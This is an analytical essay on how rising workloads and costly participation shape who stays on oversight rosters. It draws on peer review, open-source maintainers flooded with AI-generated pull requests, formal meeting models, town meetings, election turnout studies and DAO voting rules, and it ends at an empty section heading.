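The number of reviewers in ScholarOne grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, which does not suggest a shrinking roster. NISO adds that invitations more than doubled. If they only slightly more than doubled while the acceptance rate halved, researchers accepted about as many invitations in total as before, or about a third fewer per person in the larger pool. This rough calculation depends on how Silverchair counts its pool, but it fits poorly with the idea that the average reviewer is doing more and more.

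The number of invitations is also a bad measure of load. Suppose a researcher is willing to review four manuscripts a year. If she receives ten invitations, she accepts 40%, and if she receives 20, she accepts 20%, but she does the same amount of reviewing either way. Every refusal makes an editor send another invitation, so part of the fall in the acceptance rate comes from earlier refusals. Silverchair also blames poor targeting. The methods editors use most to find reviewers have the lowest acceptance rates, and inviting reviewers they already have a relationship with has the highest.

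The total also combines regions with opposite trends. Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025) found that from 2018 to 2024, reviewing rose by 93% in South Asia and 80% in Southeast Asia but fell by 1.5% in Western Europe and 5.7% in North America. Editors who keep inviting the same Western researchers might see their rosters shrink even as the overall pool grows. Bergstrom and Gross also cite research showing that a fairly small fraction of researchers does most of the reviewing, and that group's load may be rising even if the average is not.

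RoRI's *The Future of Peer Review* (2026), a report based on existing research and 39 interviews, describes peer review as at a breaking point, while Silverchair's 2026 report judges that it is still working, though unevenly and under growing strain. Silverchair's data on speed support the milder view. A runaway loop should make peer review slower, but the time from submission to acceptance fell more in 2024 than in any other year since 2018. Averages for accepted papers could still miss manuscripts stuck waiting for a reviewer.

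### Open-source maintainers in 2026

AI coding tools have made pull requests much easier to produce, so open-source software is a good place to look for both loops. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026), by Boysel and Lai, reports a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, which is a small sample. The foundation supports many large open-source projects, and the software company Red Hat sponsored the work.

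The Linux Foundation press release *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of the maintainers surveyed said contributions had grown since generative AI took off. On large projects (those with more than 50 contributors), 69% said so. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated work, and those on large projects estimated 31%.

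These percentages are people's impressions of their own queues. Nobody sampled and rated pull requests, as Halfaker and colleagues did with newcomers' edits on Wikipedia. A maintainer who has just spent an evening on three terrible submissions may overestimate how common they are. It is also often hard to tell whether a person or AI wrote a bad pull request.

Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their main concern, while those on smaller projects were more worried about code quality. Carter adds in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a blog post with the same title as the report, that 64% of maintainers on large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review. A project with hundreds of contributors can still have only a few maintainers to share the work, and being well known attracts submissions from strangers.

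The survey supports the idea that load is rising, especially on large projects, but it doesn't test whether the load is making maintainers leave. Respondents worried about burnout, but the survey didn't count resignations. A single survey also can't show a feedback loop, because that would require tracking hours per maintainer and departures on the same projects over time.

AI also helps the reviewers. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that respondents who used it said it cut their review time by more than 40%. If that were true of every review, maintainers could handle two-thirds more pull requests in the same number of hours. But the savings shrink as the work gets harder, and on the most complex tasks about one in five developers said AI slowed them down. The 40% figure, which is again the users' own estimate, can be true alongside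 Carter's figure, because a review may take fewer hours of work but more weeks to finish if it spends most of that time in a queue.

Careless reviewing is less likely to attract submissions in open source than at a journal. A journal must fill its pages, so it lowers its standard when reviews get noisier. A maintainer doesn't have to accept a set number of pull requests and can leave a doubtful one unread. But strict reviewing may not discourage submissions either. If a contributor can produce a pull request by giving an AI tool a one-sentence instruction, *c* is close to zero, and submitting is worthwhile even with a tiny chance of success.

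### Projects where the flood eased

The best-known flood of bad AI submissions has already subsided. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, said that AI slop was overwhelming the project's security reporting. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, he responded by ending the project's payments to people who found real security flaws, which had totaled $86,000 over six years. Zorz reports that by April 2026 Stenberg said curl no longer received such slop and was instead getting more and more good reports, almost all produced with the help of AI.

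Ending the payments should have discouraged people who were sending in guesses for money, since it reduced *v*. The AI tools also improved, which could explain why the remaining reports were good. One project's history isn't enough to separate these explanations. The load may not have fallen even though the slop stopped, because a maintainer can throw away a false report but has to fix a real flaw. Still, fixing a real flaw makes the program safer, so an hour spent on it is probably less demoralising than an hour spent refuting an invented one.

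de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, is more positive still. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library that lets apps display a text terminal, and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The early AI fixes he saw treated symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, they have mostly become roughly right.

De Icaza used to receive bug reports and fix the bugs himself if he had a free evening. Now a report often comes with a pull request that proposes a fix. In the roster model, such a pull request can reduce W, because correcting somebody's patch may take less time than writing one. Before reading a patch closely, de Icaza has it reviewed by two AI systems that he pays for himself, and they find problems that would take him hours to trace.

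SwiftTerm is only one library, and de Icaza acknowledges that a large project with a handful of stretched maintainers faces a harder problem. His contributors also seem unusually useful, since he describes each pull request as coming from someone who ran into a real problem while using the software.

### How one maintainer changed whose code he reviews

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a system for querying data, and two related projects. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he describes becoming overwhelmed over the previous 12 months by the number and size of pull requests. Many came from new contributors who explained the code at length but not the problem it was meant to solve. When he commented, he often got what looked like an unedited AI reply within minutes. Some people submitted more than ten pull requests in a day, and the project introduced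 a limit.

Lamb used to put newcomers first because DataFusion needed people to write code and he saw teaching them as an investment in the community. Now AI tools produce far more code than the maintainers can review, and established contributors often wait weeks for his reply because of the stream of new pull requests, though he attributes part of the delay to his own habit of starting too many things. He therefore plans to favour users of the software, past contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history on other projects.

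He hasn't quit, so a count of maintainers would show no change, but he now protects his time by giving less of it to strangers. He admits that this makes it hard for newcomers, who need a track record before anyone will look at their work and can't build one until someone does. He is confident that motivated people will find a way.

The roster model shows what could be lost if some of them don't. Suppose a project has 1,500 hours of work a month and its roster is on course to settle at 25. Turning away strangers cuts the work to 1,000 hours, which should let the roster grow to 50. But if the policy also reduces recruitment from two people a month to 1.5, the roster settles at (1.5 − 1)/0.02, which is still 25. With these assumed numbers, losing one recruit every two months cancels the entire gain in roster size. Those 25 people would each work 40 hours a month instead of 60, and more of them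 would be people the maintainers already knew.

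## Why those who stay are not a cross-section

Lamb's plan affects who joins DataFusion's roster as well as how many people do. Even when a duty is open to everyone, those who take part tend to differ from those who don't, because the same effort is worth more to some people than to others. Economists have developed this idea most fully for public meetings.

### A model of costly meetings

*Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models a group that has to choose a policy, such as a limit on fishing. Each person has a favourite policy and is worse off the further the outcome is from it. Everyone decides independently whether to attend a meeting, and attending has a cost *c* in time and travel. The meeting adopts a compromise between the attendees' favourite policies, such as the mean or median. This policy also applies to those who stay at home. If nobody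 attends, a default policy applies.

In equilibrium, nobody would do better by changing their own decision to attend or stay away. Osborne and colleagues imagine that people know from experience who usually attends and what those attendees want.

The paper proves three main results, each under fairly broad conditions. First, people with moderate views stay away. Second, only a small fraction of a large population attends. Third, when the compromise is the median and there is even a slight chance that people will be unable to come, the outcome varies at random from one meeting to the next and is often extreme. All three follow because attending is worthwhile only if it changes the outcome enough to matter.

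### Who attends when the outcome is the mean

Suppose 101 people each favour a different policy, numbered in whole steps from −50 to 50, and the meeting adopts the mean of the attendees' favourites. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their favourite, so someone ten steps away loses 100.

If *k* people attend and their mean is 0, an attendee at position *x* can work out what would happen without her. The mean of the others would be −x/(k − 1), which is k/(k − 1) times as far from her as before. She attends if the extra loss would be at least as large as the cost:

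x² × [(k/(k − 1))² − 1] ≥ c

Rearranging gives the attendance condition, where |x| is her distance from the outcome:

|x| ≥ (k − 1) × √(c/(2k − 1))

By the same reasoning, someone stays at home if joining would reduce their loss by no more than *c*, which means that

|x| ≤ (k + 1) × √(c/(2k + 1))

A pattern of attendance is an equilibrium if everyone who attends meets the first condition and everyone who stays at home meets the second.

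| Cost | Number attending | Who attends | Minimum distance for attendees | Maximum distance for absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 37 to 50 at each end | 36.4 | 38.4 |
| 400 | 10 | 46 to 50 at each end | 41.3 | 48.0 |

When the burden of attending is 100, the person at 37 comes because she would gain 103 by doing so. The person at 36 would gain only 88, and the person at 10 about 7, so they stay at home. Moderates have less reason to come because they would move the mean less and because they are already close to the outcome, so they care less about each step.

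There are other equilibria. At a cost of 100, the 26 people at position 38 or further out could attend while everyone else stayed at home. At a cost of 400, the people at 49 and 50 always attend, but anyone between 42 and 48 could be among the rest of the ten.

At a cost of 100, full attendance is not an equilibrium, because in a meeting of 101 even the person at 50 would lose only an extra 50 by leaving. No more than 51 people can attend in equilibrium, even if a million people have favourites between −50 and 50. With 52 attending, each would have to be more than 50 steps from the outcome, and nobody is that far away.

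If a heavier load raises the cost of taking part from 100 to 400, attendance falls from 28 to 10, and in the equilibria shown in the table the least extreme attendees drop out. This is the third link of the proposed chain. But the outcome is 0 in both cases, which is the mean of all 101 people and the decision they would have reached if everyone had come. The attendees are unrepresentative, but those at the two ends balance each other.

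They need not cancel out in a lopsided population. Suppose 95 people favour 0 and six favour 50, and the burden of attending is again 100. In equilibrium, all six of the minority but only six of the majority attend, and the outcome is 25, although the population mean is about 3. If one more member of the majority came, the outcome would fall to about 23 and each of the 95 would gain 92. But the person who came would also bear the burden of 100, so they stay at home. This is Olson's free riding, and it helps the minority here because the majority has more people to rely on.

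Real people also differ in how much of a burden attending is for them. Osborne and colleagues note that at least some of their results still hold if this burden has a minimum and is unrelated to people's views. People then attend if the burden is small relative to the distance between their views and the outcome, so a retired person with fairly mild views might come while a busy person with stronger ones stays home.

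### When the outcome is the median

The median behaves differently because one person can move it a long way, even in a large meeting. Osborne (2000), in *Understanding Participatory Democracy*, gives the example of a parent-teacher meeting at which five parents want no homework and five want three hours a day. The median is an hour and a half. One more parent who wants no homework can reduce it to zero by attending. If the parents in the middle instead wanted 25, 30 and 35 minutes, the same newcomer would reduce the median by only two and a half minutes and might prefer to stay at home.

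So the median gives people a strong reason to attend only if there is a wide gap between the attendees on either side of the middle. Attendance can still be high. If the median decides for the 101 people in the earlier example, and attending has a cost of 100, there is an equilibrium in which everyone attends except the 11 people from −5 to 5. The person at 6 attends because without her the median would move from 0 to −6. The result that few people attend therefore needs an extra assumption when the median decides.

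Osborne and colleagues prove that the number of people who plan to attend a meeting stays below a fixed limit as the population grows, provided there is some chance, however small, that something such as a flat tyre will keep each of them away. In a large meeting, the two sides are then unlikely to turn up in exactly equal numbers, so each person is unlikely to change the outcome, and fewer people bother to come.

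The outcome also becomes unpredictable. If each of the ten parents has a 10% chance of missing the meeting, the two camps are the same size at about 46% of meetings. At the other meetings, the larger camp gets exactly what it wants, so the school could abolish homework one year and require three hours the next.

Osborne and colleagues give examples of similar swings. In Rhode Island, sport fishers who wanted conservation and commercial fishers who wanted larger catches turned up in lopsided numbers at two successive hearings, and the policy favoured first one group and then the other. The same thing happened in New England with two groups of fishers who used different kinds of nets. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen as illustrations and don't show how often policies swing this way.

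### A mistake in the proof

De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni (2004), in *Meetings with costly participation*, a comment on the original paper, showed that one of the proofs about the median was wrong. Osborne and colleagues had concluded that an even number of people always attend, half on each side of an empty middle, but De Sinopoli and Iannantuoni constructed an equilibrium with an odd number. In that case the middle isn't empty, because the outcome is the middle attendee's favourite policy.

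A group of six people shows how this can happen. Their favourites are −11, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 11, their losses are again squared distances, and attending adds 20 to a person's loss. If the people at −11, 1 and 3 attend, the outcome is 1. The person at 1 attends because without her the outcome would be −4, which would give her a loss of 25. The people at −3 and −1 would gain only 12 and 3 by attending, so they stay at home. The person at 11 also stays at home, because she would move the outcome only from 1 to 2 and gain 19. In this equilibrium, two of the moderates attend and one of the two most extreme people does not.

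Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2005) accepted the correction in their reply, *Meetings with Costly Participation*, and worked out all the equilibria for the median. Each equilibrium still has a stretch of moderate positions with no attendees, but if an odd number of people attend, that stretch lies on only one side of the outcome. In the group of six, the stretch runs from −11 to 1. People with sufficiently extreme views still always attend, and in this group the person on the right would have come if her favourite had been 12 instead of 11. When favourites are evenly spaced, as in the example with 101 people, no equilibrium has an odd number of attendees. The attendance condition for the mean still holds.

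The corrected model applies to oversight decisions on which people disagree and every participant has some influence, such as setting a forum's rules. It fits less well when one maintainer can settle a pull request or one token holder can outvote hundreds of others.

### Clam companies at public meetings

Turner and Weninger (2004), in *Meetings with costly participation*, tested the prediction about moderates on companies that harvest two kinds of clam, surf clams and ocean quahogs, off the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States. Each year, after public meetings, a regional council limits the catch of each species. Turner and Weninger used the minutes to record which of 87 companies attended each of 19 meetings between 1990 and 1998. Their data also include the companies that stayed away, which is rare in research on meetings. The data cover 1,168 decisions to attend or not, fewer than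 87 times 19 because some companies entered or left the industry.

Companies need quota, a tradable right to a share of the permitted catch. A company that owns a lot of quota and few boats benefits from a low catch limit, which makes quota scarce and expensive. A company with boats and processing plants but little quota wants a high limit. Turner and Weninger therefore placed each company on a scale from −1 (only quota) to 1 (only boats or plants). The scale matched reasonably well with what companies asked for at meetings, although for surf clams Turner and Weninger had to leave out one unusual company to get the expected pattern.

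They then used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic changes the odds of attending. They included the square of a company's position, so a positive coefficient on that term means attendance rises towards both ends of the scale. After they adjusted for size, distance and year, the coefficient was positive but not clearly different from zero.

The result was much clearer in years when the limit actually restricted the catch, with a coefficient of 1.19 that was statistically significant at the 1% level. In the other years, the effect disappeared. The theory predicts this difference, because when companies don't want to catch as much as the limit allows, quota is not scarce and they have little to disagree about. The difference would be harder to explain if companies at the ends of the scale attended simply because they liked meetings.

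Turner and Weninger also estimated how much each characteristic mattered for a company that was average in every respect, which had a 1.2% chance of attending a given meeting.

| Change | Effect on the chance of attending (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Position one standard deviation towards boats and plants | +1.1 |
| Position one standard deviation towards quota | +0.5 |
| One standard deviation more boats | +1.1 |
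| One standard deviation more processing plants | +0.8 |
| One standard deviation further from the meeting | −1.2 |
| Becoming an official industry adviser | +2.1 |

These changes are large relative to 1.2%, and several roughly double it. However, actual attendance was about 13%, because some companies came often and most never came. The estimates for an average company may therefore be a poor guide to how much an extreme position mattered for companies that came often.

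Larger and more influential companies were also more likely to attend. A company with a large fleet gains or loses more from the same change in the limit than a company with one boat. Advisers could speak in the council's debates, whereas other members of the public usually had to wait for questions. Attendance therefore depended on companies' stakes and the influence they expected to have, as well as on how extreme their preferences were.

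The companies that owned only quota were an exception. They were at the end of the scale, but only seven of the 49 ever attended a meeting, compared with 20 of the other 38. Turner and Weninger suggest that these companies stayed away because they were small and because fishermen disliked absentee owners, which made meetings unpleasant for them. That is plausible, but the finding about extreme companies then depends on treating more than half of the companies separately. The explanation also implies that an unfriendly meeting can keep out people with strong interests.

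Turner and Weninger also considered other explanations. Larger companies may attend because they know more about the clam stocks, and the data can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of size. Companies might also attend to find out what the regulators are planning, but the council already mails out much of that information, and many of the companies that attended argued for a particular limit.

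It is less certain whether the attendees changed the limits. Only council members could vote. Turner and Weninger looked for a statistical link between who attended and how the limits changed, but the results were uninformative. They had to rely on individual cases, such as a year in which the staff recommended raising the surf clam limit by 5% and the council raised it by 10%, mainly at the industry's request.

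### Regulars with several motives

The clam study is about companies, which attend meetings mostly for money. Citizens attend for more varied reasons. Many Massachusetts towns hold an annual meeting where any registered voter can vote on local laws and spending. For *Is Participatory Democracy Representative?*, Rolheiser and Saiz surveyed people at six of these meetings in 2013. About 2% of the adults in the six towns attended (1,235 of 64,064), and 328 attendees returned the questionnaire.

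Sixty percent of respondents said they had also attended the previous five annual meetings. If respondents were typical of attendees, about 1.2% of adults made up a majority at every meeting. The true share of regulars may be lower, because regulars are probably more willing than people who came once to fill in a questionnaire about town meetings.

Some attendees had an obvious interest in the decisions. Town employees were 15.2% of attendees but 6.8% of the population, although some may have been there as part of their job. Almost 95% of attendees owned their home, compared with about 70% of residents, but their homes were no more valuable than those of other owners.

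The regulars also seemed unusually public-spirited. They were more likely than occasional attendees to volunteer and belong to civic organisations, and half had served on a town committee, twice the share among the others. They had lived in their town for an average of 30 years, compared with 18 for the others. Many must therefore be motivated reviewers who also have a stake in the decisions, such as a homeowner who has spent years on the planning board and benefits when it blocks new housing.

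Some evidence suggests that the interests of the people who attend affect the decisions. Saiz (2011), in *The median voter didn't show up*, found that New England towns governed by assemblies paid their employees about 4% to 10% more than towns governed by elected representatives. The difference was larger where fewer people attended and where employees had more voting power. Towns that keep assemblies may differ from the others in ways that also affect pay, but the result held when Saiz added nearby places in New York State as a comparison group.

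Planning meetings attract a similar crowd. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, matched thousands of comments about housing to voter records and found that older people, men, long-standing residents and homeowners were more likely to speak. Even so, Cuttner, Hubert and Montagnes show with a formal model that such a meeting can be useful. A developer who learns from it what opponents object to can offer a compromise they will accept, and may be able to build a larger project than without the meeting. Someone who listens to a biased group can allow for the bias, which is impossible when the decision is made by counting the votes of those present.

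The prediction about extreme views also fails at some meetings. Rolheiser and Saiz describe an earlier study of three public meetings on the environment in Wisconsin. At one, the people who stayed away held more extreme views than those who came. At another, those who came held the more extreme views. Attendees tended to be older and better educated than citizens in general, but on average their opinions were close to those of the wider public.

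### Reviewers who always accept

*Problems with open participation in peer review* (García, Rodriguez-Sánchez and Fdez-Valdivia, 2017) applies the costly meeting model to journals that let anyone review a manuscript without an invitation. It also predicts few reviewers, extreme recommendations and, if the median recommendation decides, random outcomes. Most journals invite reviewers instead, so the mix of reviewers depends on who accepts.

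In The Transmitter's *Lack of reviewers threatens robustness of neuroscience literature*, Jakob Voigts estimates how much influence a group of eager reviewers could gain in this way. Suppose a share *f* of a field always accepts an invitation, everyone else accepts a share *a* of the time, and editors invite people at random. Out of every 100 invitations, 100f go to the eager group, which accepts them all. The other 100(1 − f) go to everyone else, who accept 100a(1 − f). The eager group's share of the reviews is therefore

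f/(f + a(1 − f))

If the others accept 20% of their invitations, the eager group supplies half of all reviews when *f* = 0.2(1 − *f*), which makes *f* one sixth, or about 17 people in a field of 100. If each manuscript has three reviewers, this group also has a majority on half of the manuscripts. If the others accepted half of their invitations, the eager group would have to be a third of the field to supply half of the reviews.

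Voigts takes the 20% from a survey of editors at major neuroscience journals, who reported in 2024 and 2025 that researchers accept between 20% and 50% of requests. But that rate covers all researchers, including the eager group. If a sixth of the field always accepted and the rest accepted 20% of the time, the overall rate would be 33%. For the overall rate to be 20%, the rest must accept less than 20% of the time, and the eager group's share of the reviews becomes f/0.2, where f is its share of the field. A tenth of the field, rather than a sixth, could then supply half of the reviews, so Voigts's calculation understates the problem on this point.

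Other assumptions overstate it. Nobody can accept every invitation if they get too many, and an editor who notices the same few names can invite somebody else. More importantly, Voigts is worried about a group whose members share a mistake or a strong opinion, but eager reviewers don't necessarily agree with each other. If they supplied half of the reviews but were split evenly between two rival camps, each camp would have a majority on only about 16% of manuscripts.

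The calculation therefore shows that a small group can do much of the reviewing even if nobody intends it, but not that the group is biased. Voigts suggests that people with strong opinions are more likely to accept invitations to review. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the views of people who accepted an invitation with those of people who declined the same one.

### How unequal attrition changes a roster

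The models so far describe a single decision to attend or accept. On a roster that lasts for years, small differences in how quickly people leave can add up. Suppose a roster starts with 1,000 people, of whom 5% are interested parties. Each month 1% of the interested parties leave and 8% of the others do, and nobody joins. After *t* months, the ratio of interested parties to others is

(5/95) × (0.99/0.92)^t

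| Months | Interested parties | Others | Interested parties' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 12 | 44 | 349 | 11% |
| 24 | 39 | 128 | 23% |
| 36 | 35 | 47 | 42% |
| 48 | 31 | 17 | 64% |

The interested parties become a majority after a little over 40 months, even though their number has fallen and none of them has changed their behaviour. A manager who kept a list of known interested parties would see it get shorter each year.

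These rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. Losing 8% a month means losing 63% a year, far more than the Wikipedia survey suggested for administrators. If the others left at 2% a month, the interested parties would make up only 8% of the roster after four years and would need about 24 years to reach half. In both cases the roster shrinks greatly before the interested parties have a majority. At 8% a month, only about 67 people are left by then, so the managers would have noticed that something was wrong.

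None of the studies described so far compares how quickly interested parties and everyone else leave an oversight roster. Interested parties might stay longer because the duty is worth more to them. But someone who joined to influence one decision has little reason to stay once that decision is made. Many of the reasons volunteers gave for leaving, such as a new job, also have no clear connection to whether they had a stake in the decisions.

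The same arithmetic applies to any trait that makes people stay. If the 5% who leave slowly are the most skilled reviewers, they will make up 64% of the roster after four years, and the average quality of a review may improve as the roster shrinks. If they are like the people in Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment who would rather help than leave a task to someone else, those who remain will be unusually generous. In either case, the roster would still be a poor sample of opinion, which matters more for deciding a forum's rules than for finding a bug.

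Conflict may also affect who stays. Volunteers who hate arguments are probably quicker to leave a moderation team than those who don't mind them, so the moderators who remain may be better at handling quarrels or more inclined to start them. A manager therefore can't tell from a shrinking roster alone whether the remaining people are better or worse at the job. To find out, the manager could record skill, opinions and outside interests when people join, and later compare those who left with those who stayed.

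### How newcomers change the mix

The example of unequal attrition assumes that nobody joins, which is rarely true for long. Suppose new people join every month, and 5% of them are interested parties, as in the original roster. If each group leaves at the same rate as before, the interested parties' share eventually settles at about 30%, because they stay eight times as long as the others on average. This recruitment keeps them from becoming a majority, but it doesn't bring their share back down to 5%.

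In the long run, the interested parties' share of the roster doesn't depend on how many people join. Ten recruits a month would support a roster of about 170 people and 60 would support about 1,000, with the same mix in both. A recruitment drive that brings in a typical group would lower that share at first, but the newcomers without a stake would then leave faster than those with one, as their predecessors did. To lower the share permanently, managers would have to change who joins or how quickly people without a stake leave.

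If more than one in nine newcomers is an interested party, interested parties eventually become the majority. People with a stake in a decision have more reason to join than people without one, so open recruitment can make a roster less representative.

Rolheiser and Saiz saw newcomers change the mix of people at the town meetings they visited. Before a vote on rezoning some land, the developer came in with a group of his workers, and he left shortly after the vote. Some of the workers said it was their first town meeting. A vote on keeping chickens in back gardens drew residents much younger than the usual crowd. A woman in her eighties said she had never seen so many young people at a town meeting and guessed that they had come because of the chickens.

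## Frequent votes, low turnout and delegated power

A town with more to argue about may call more meetings, so attendance figures alone can't show whether frequent meetings tire people out. Elections allow better comparisons because neighbouring places sometimes vote a different number of times before the same national election, for reasons that have little to do with how keen their residents are to vote.

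### More elections, slightly fewer voters

*Election Frequency and Voter Turnout* (Kostelka, Krejcova and colleagues, 2023) uses the dates of elections and referendums in 22 European democracies between 1939 and 2019 to build an index that adds up each country's past votes, giving less weight to older ones. The published effects imply that a vote held one year before an election counts about 37% as much as one held just before it, and a vote held two years before counts about 14%.

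The main model in *Election Frequency and Voter Turnout* covers 320 national legislative elections, in which turnout averaged 75%. It compares each country with itself over time and adjusts for that country's long-term trend. The model estimates that one extra point on the election frequency index lowers turnout by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.7 to 4.1). A separate vote just before the election therefore lowers turnout by about three points, and a vote a year earlier lowers it by about one point. Local and European elections had nearly the same effect as national ones.

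Countries may hold more referendums in turbulent periods, and the turbulence itself could affect turnout. Kostelka and colleagues therefore also used two natural experiments. In one, 317 English constituencies held local elections in May 2017, five weeks before a general election, while the other 216 did not. General election turnout in the 317 constituencies was 3.1 percentage points higher than in the others in 2015 and 3.0 points higher in 2019, but only 1.8 points higher in 2017. Depending on the model, the local elections reduced general election turnout by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

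The other experiment comes from the German state of Hesse, where municipalities and districts elect their leaders on different dates. An earlier analysis by Garmann found no effect on turnout in federal elections, but it assumed that each extra day since the last local election mattered equally. Kostelka and colleagues reanalysed the same data, looking only at whether a local election had taken place in the previous 100 days, and found a drop in turnout of 0.3 to 0.9 points. They had a reason to expect the effect to fade quickly, but their result is weaker evidence than the English one because it appeared only after they changed the measure.

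Combining elections has a much larger effect than any of these. Someone already at the polling station can fill in another ballot paper in a minute. Leininger, Rudolph and Zittlau (2016) estimate that holding a mayoral election on the same day as a European election in Germany raised turnout in the European election by about ten percentage points.

Kostelka (2025), in *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, studied why frequent elections put people off by describing a fictional voter called Peter to 12,221 people in five countries. Peter usually votes, but he was busy at work and skipped a legislative election. Kostelka randomly varied how many other elections Peter had voted in that year. People rated his absence from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable). The average rating was 4.48 if there had been no other elections and 4.89 if there had been three.

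The change was about the same among people interested in politics and those who considered voting a duty. This is mild evidence against the idea that a heavier load discourages only less committed voters. But people who excuse Peter may still vote themselves. Even if everyone's sense of duty weakened equally, the people who were already close to not voting would be the first to stop.

### Fatigue inside the polling booth

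Combining elections saves voters trips to the polls but makes ballots longer. *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour* (Augenblick and Nicholson, 2016) examines how voters treat contests further down the ballot. The same contest appears lower on some ballots because some areas have more local contests above it. If voters in those areas treat it differently, and the areas are otherwise comparable, the number of earlier decisions is the likely reason.

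Voters who had faced more decisions were more likely to leave the contest blank, choose the first candidate listed or vote for the status quo. *The effects of choice context on decision-making*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that moving a proposition ten places down the ballot raised the "no" vote by 1.3 percentage points and blank votes by 0.7. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this fatigue, voters would have abstained 8% less often, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

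Turnout figures would not show any of this, because these people did vote but had disengaged by the time they reached the later questions. Their shortcut at least favoured leaving the law unchanged. In an organisation where approving is the easiest option, the same fatigue would let bad proposals through.

### Who benefits when few people vote

Most American school districts hold "off-cycle" board elections, on days with no national or state election, and turnout is much lower as a result. Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, argues that this helps the best-organised group, for two reasons. Its members have a lot at stake and vote whatever the date, so they make up more of the electorate. The group's campaigning also has more effect, since 500 extra supporters are 5% of the votes when 10,000 people vote but 1.25% when 40,000 do.

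In school elections, the best-organised group is usually the teachers' union, which wants higher pay. Anzia compared 672 districts in eight states where some districts voted off-cycle and others did not, adjusting for the state and for each district's size, wealth and student population. Off-cycle districts paid new teachers 1.5% more, teachers with a master's degree and ten years' experience 3.8% more, and teachers at the top of the scale 4.2% more. In California, that 4.2% is about $3,000 a year.

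A strong union might win both off-cycle elections and high pay, so a link between the two doesn't show that the timing raises pay. Anzia's results hardly changed when she adjusted for union membership, but she accepts that membership is a crude measure of strength and that the adjustment doesn't fully solve the problem. Texas provided a better test when a 2006 law forced about a fifth of its school districts to move their elections to the same day as national ones. Anzia (2012), in *The Election Timing Effect*, found that these districts then gave teachers significantly smaller raises. The districts hadn't chosen the change, so union strength is a less likely explanation.

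However, teachers don't seem to dominate the vote. Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2018), in *Off-Cycle and Over-the-Hill*, examined more than 10,000 referendums on school taxes and borrowing in California, Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin. They used voter records to compare who turned out in the same district at different kinds of election. School employees' share of voters was at most one or two percentage points higher in special elections than in presidential elections. School employees rarely made up more than a tenth of the electorate, and most of the referendums were not close enough for such a small shift to change the result.

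Older people gained far more, making up nearly half of the voters at a typical special election, a share 20 to 40% larger than at a presidential one. In three of the four states, proposals for school taxes and borrowing failed more often at special elections, perhaps because few older voters have children at school. In Texas, they passed more often at special elections. Kogan and colleagues suspect this is because Texas freezes school property taxes for homeowners once they turn 65, so a rise costs them nothing.

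The two sets of results are compatible, because a union can influence a board through endorsements and campaigning even if its members cast few of the votes. But they differ on who gains control when others stay away. Teachers are an organised group with a direct financial interest, whereas retired people mostly vote out of habit and each have less at stake. Low turnout shifted policy in both cases, and in the referendums the shift was usually against the organised group.

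### Voters who come and go

If turnout is 50% at every vote, the same half of the citizens may vote each time, or everyone may vote half of the time. In the second case, if people decide independently each time, 99.9% of them will take part in at least one of ten votes. That is about twice as many people as in the first case, with the same turnout.

Switzerland is a good place to look for the difference because it holds several rounds of national votes a year. Turnout in these votes averaged 49.7% over five years, according to the Federal Statistical Office (FSO) leaflet *Politics* (2024). In FORS's *Participation rate in federal votes (part2)* (2019), 1,575 people reported how many of ten federal votes they would normally take part in. Of these, 50.5% said all ten, 44% gave a number in between and 3.9% said none.

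These answers imply an average turnout of about 80%, far above the real figure, so people must have overstated how often they vote, or non-voters must have avoided the survey. The share of permanent abstainers is therefore probably much higher than 3.9%. But selective voters also appear in research on actual behaviour, and a researcher who studied voting in the canton of Geneva told Swissinfo that they make up a large part of the electorate.

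Occasional voters can act as a reserve because they can skip three votes and still return for the fourth, whereas a moderator who resigns from fatigue has to be replaced. However, the Geneva researcher describes selective voters as similar to people who never vote, with little interest in politics and little knowledge of it. When a vote attracts little interest, regular voters therefore decide the outcome, and they are not typical of everyone entitled to vote.

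### How a DAO votes

Compound, an online lending service, has fairly typical rules for a DAO.

1. **Tokens.** Compound has ten million governance tokens, called COMP. Anyone can buy them on a market.
2. **Registration.** Owning tokens is often not enough to vote. At Compound, holders must first assign their votes to themselves or to someone else.
3. **Proposal.** In 2024, a member needed at least 25,000 votes to submit a proposal.
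4. **Vote and quorum.** Voting lasted about three days. A proposal passed if it had more votes for than against and at least 400,000 in favour, so 4% of all tokens could be enough.
5. **Execution.** After a waiting period of two days, anyone could trigger the code, and no official had to approve it.

Voting on the blockchain can involve high transaction fees, so many DAOs vote more cheaply on a website such as Snapshot. *Slaying the Dragon* points out that the results of these votes aren't automatically binding and that the people in charge may not honour them.

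Some DAOs require holders to lock up, or "stake", their tokens before they can vote, so that they can't sell them. This protects against people who buy a large block of tokens, vote for something that enriches them and then sell. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, ten of which relied on buying tokens on the open market. None of the staking DAOs they examined had suffered such an attack.

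### Unequal ownership and abstention

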